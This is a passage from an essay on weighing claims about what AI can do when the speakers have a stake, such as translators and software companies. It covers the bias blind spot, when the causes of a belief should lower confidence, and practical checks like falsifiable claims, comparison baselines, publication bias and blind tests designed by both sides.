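
Noticing only one side's stake can be worse than noticing neither. Suppose a translator says AI can't do her job, a software company says it can, and each statement should get a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The statements cancel out, so a listener who started at even odds should stay there. But if the listener discounts the translator's statement and treats the company as a disinterested judge, the company's statement gets a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The listener's odds become 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3 to 1, which makes them 84 percent sure that AI can do the job.

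### Seeing bias in others but not in oneself

Psychologists have found that people make this kind of one-sided judgement about bias in general. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how this bias could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a 2023 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports the same pattern across cultures and in medicine, investing and law. These studies weren't about AI, but nothing suggests that AI would be an exception.

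Ballantyne explains that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which misses most biases. People also assume that they see the world as it is, so they suspect anyone who disagrees of being biased. In one experiment that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more influence to his self-interest than supporters did. A translator who dislikes a company's claims about AI is therefore likely to overestimate how much money influenced them, and the company is likely to make the same mistake about her claims.

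Thinking harder may not help. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but Ballantyne notes that this can leave people even more convinced they were right. He compares the problem to that of a pilot short of oxygen in a small aircraft at high altitude, who can feel clear-headed while making serious mistakes. She needs an oxygen gauge to detect the problem, because the lack of oxygen also affects her when she rechecks her calculations.

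Philosophers have asked when the cause of a belief should worry the person who holds it. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth and Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He worried that he accepted the distinction only because he had gone to Oxford.

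Vavova argues that such a discovery should lower people's confidence when it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. In one of her examples, a person becomes convinced by data on pet therapy, then learns that the experimenters had used hidden images to bias half of the participants. The person can't reply, "The data are compelling, so I must have been in the other half," because the images may be why the data seem compelling.

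A translator's case is less clear than Cohen's. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, so the difference in opinion between their students looked suspicious. The translator might have a higher opinion of machine translation if she were an accountant, but that could be because she would know less about translation. Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that people in such cases have a reason to try to settle the worry. The translator could, for example, grade a batch of translations without knowing which ones a machine had produced.

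### What to check instead of motives

Readers can start by asking what would show that a claim is wrong. "AI can't translate contracts" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which system, which contracts or how many mistakes are acceptable. Readers can more easily check a claim like "This model reversed the meaning of a clause in 3 of 200 leases in June," whoever makes it. The total also shows that the speaker didn't look only at the mistakes. For forecasts, readers can check how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out.

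Checking what a figure is compared with can also settle more than arguing about motives. Kumar and colleagues say that critics and defenders of AI mostly agree on how much energy a chatbot uses. By their figures, a year of heavy use causes about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, while the average American causes about 14 tonnes a year, roughly 1,300 times as much. A reader can check both numbers without knowing who pays the critics. Kumar and colleagues take more seriously the objection that the whole industry is growing too fast, which this comparison doesn't answer.

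Readers can also ask whether the opposite result would have been made public. In the forum discussion, Bouchard asked whether Microsoft, which published a report that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, would have published one that dismissed the model's abilities as mere tricks. If it wouldn't have, the published report is weaker evidence, even if every experiment in it was honest. The same question applies to a translators' association that commissions a study of machine translation. Readers can trust the result more if the researchers announced their methods in advance and promised to publish whatever they found.

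The best evidence may come from tests that opponents design together, because each side has reason to look for ways the other could cheat. A translators' association and a software company could agree on a random sample of contracts, choose lawyers to grade the translations without knowing which are machine-made, and decide beforehand what score would count as a failure.
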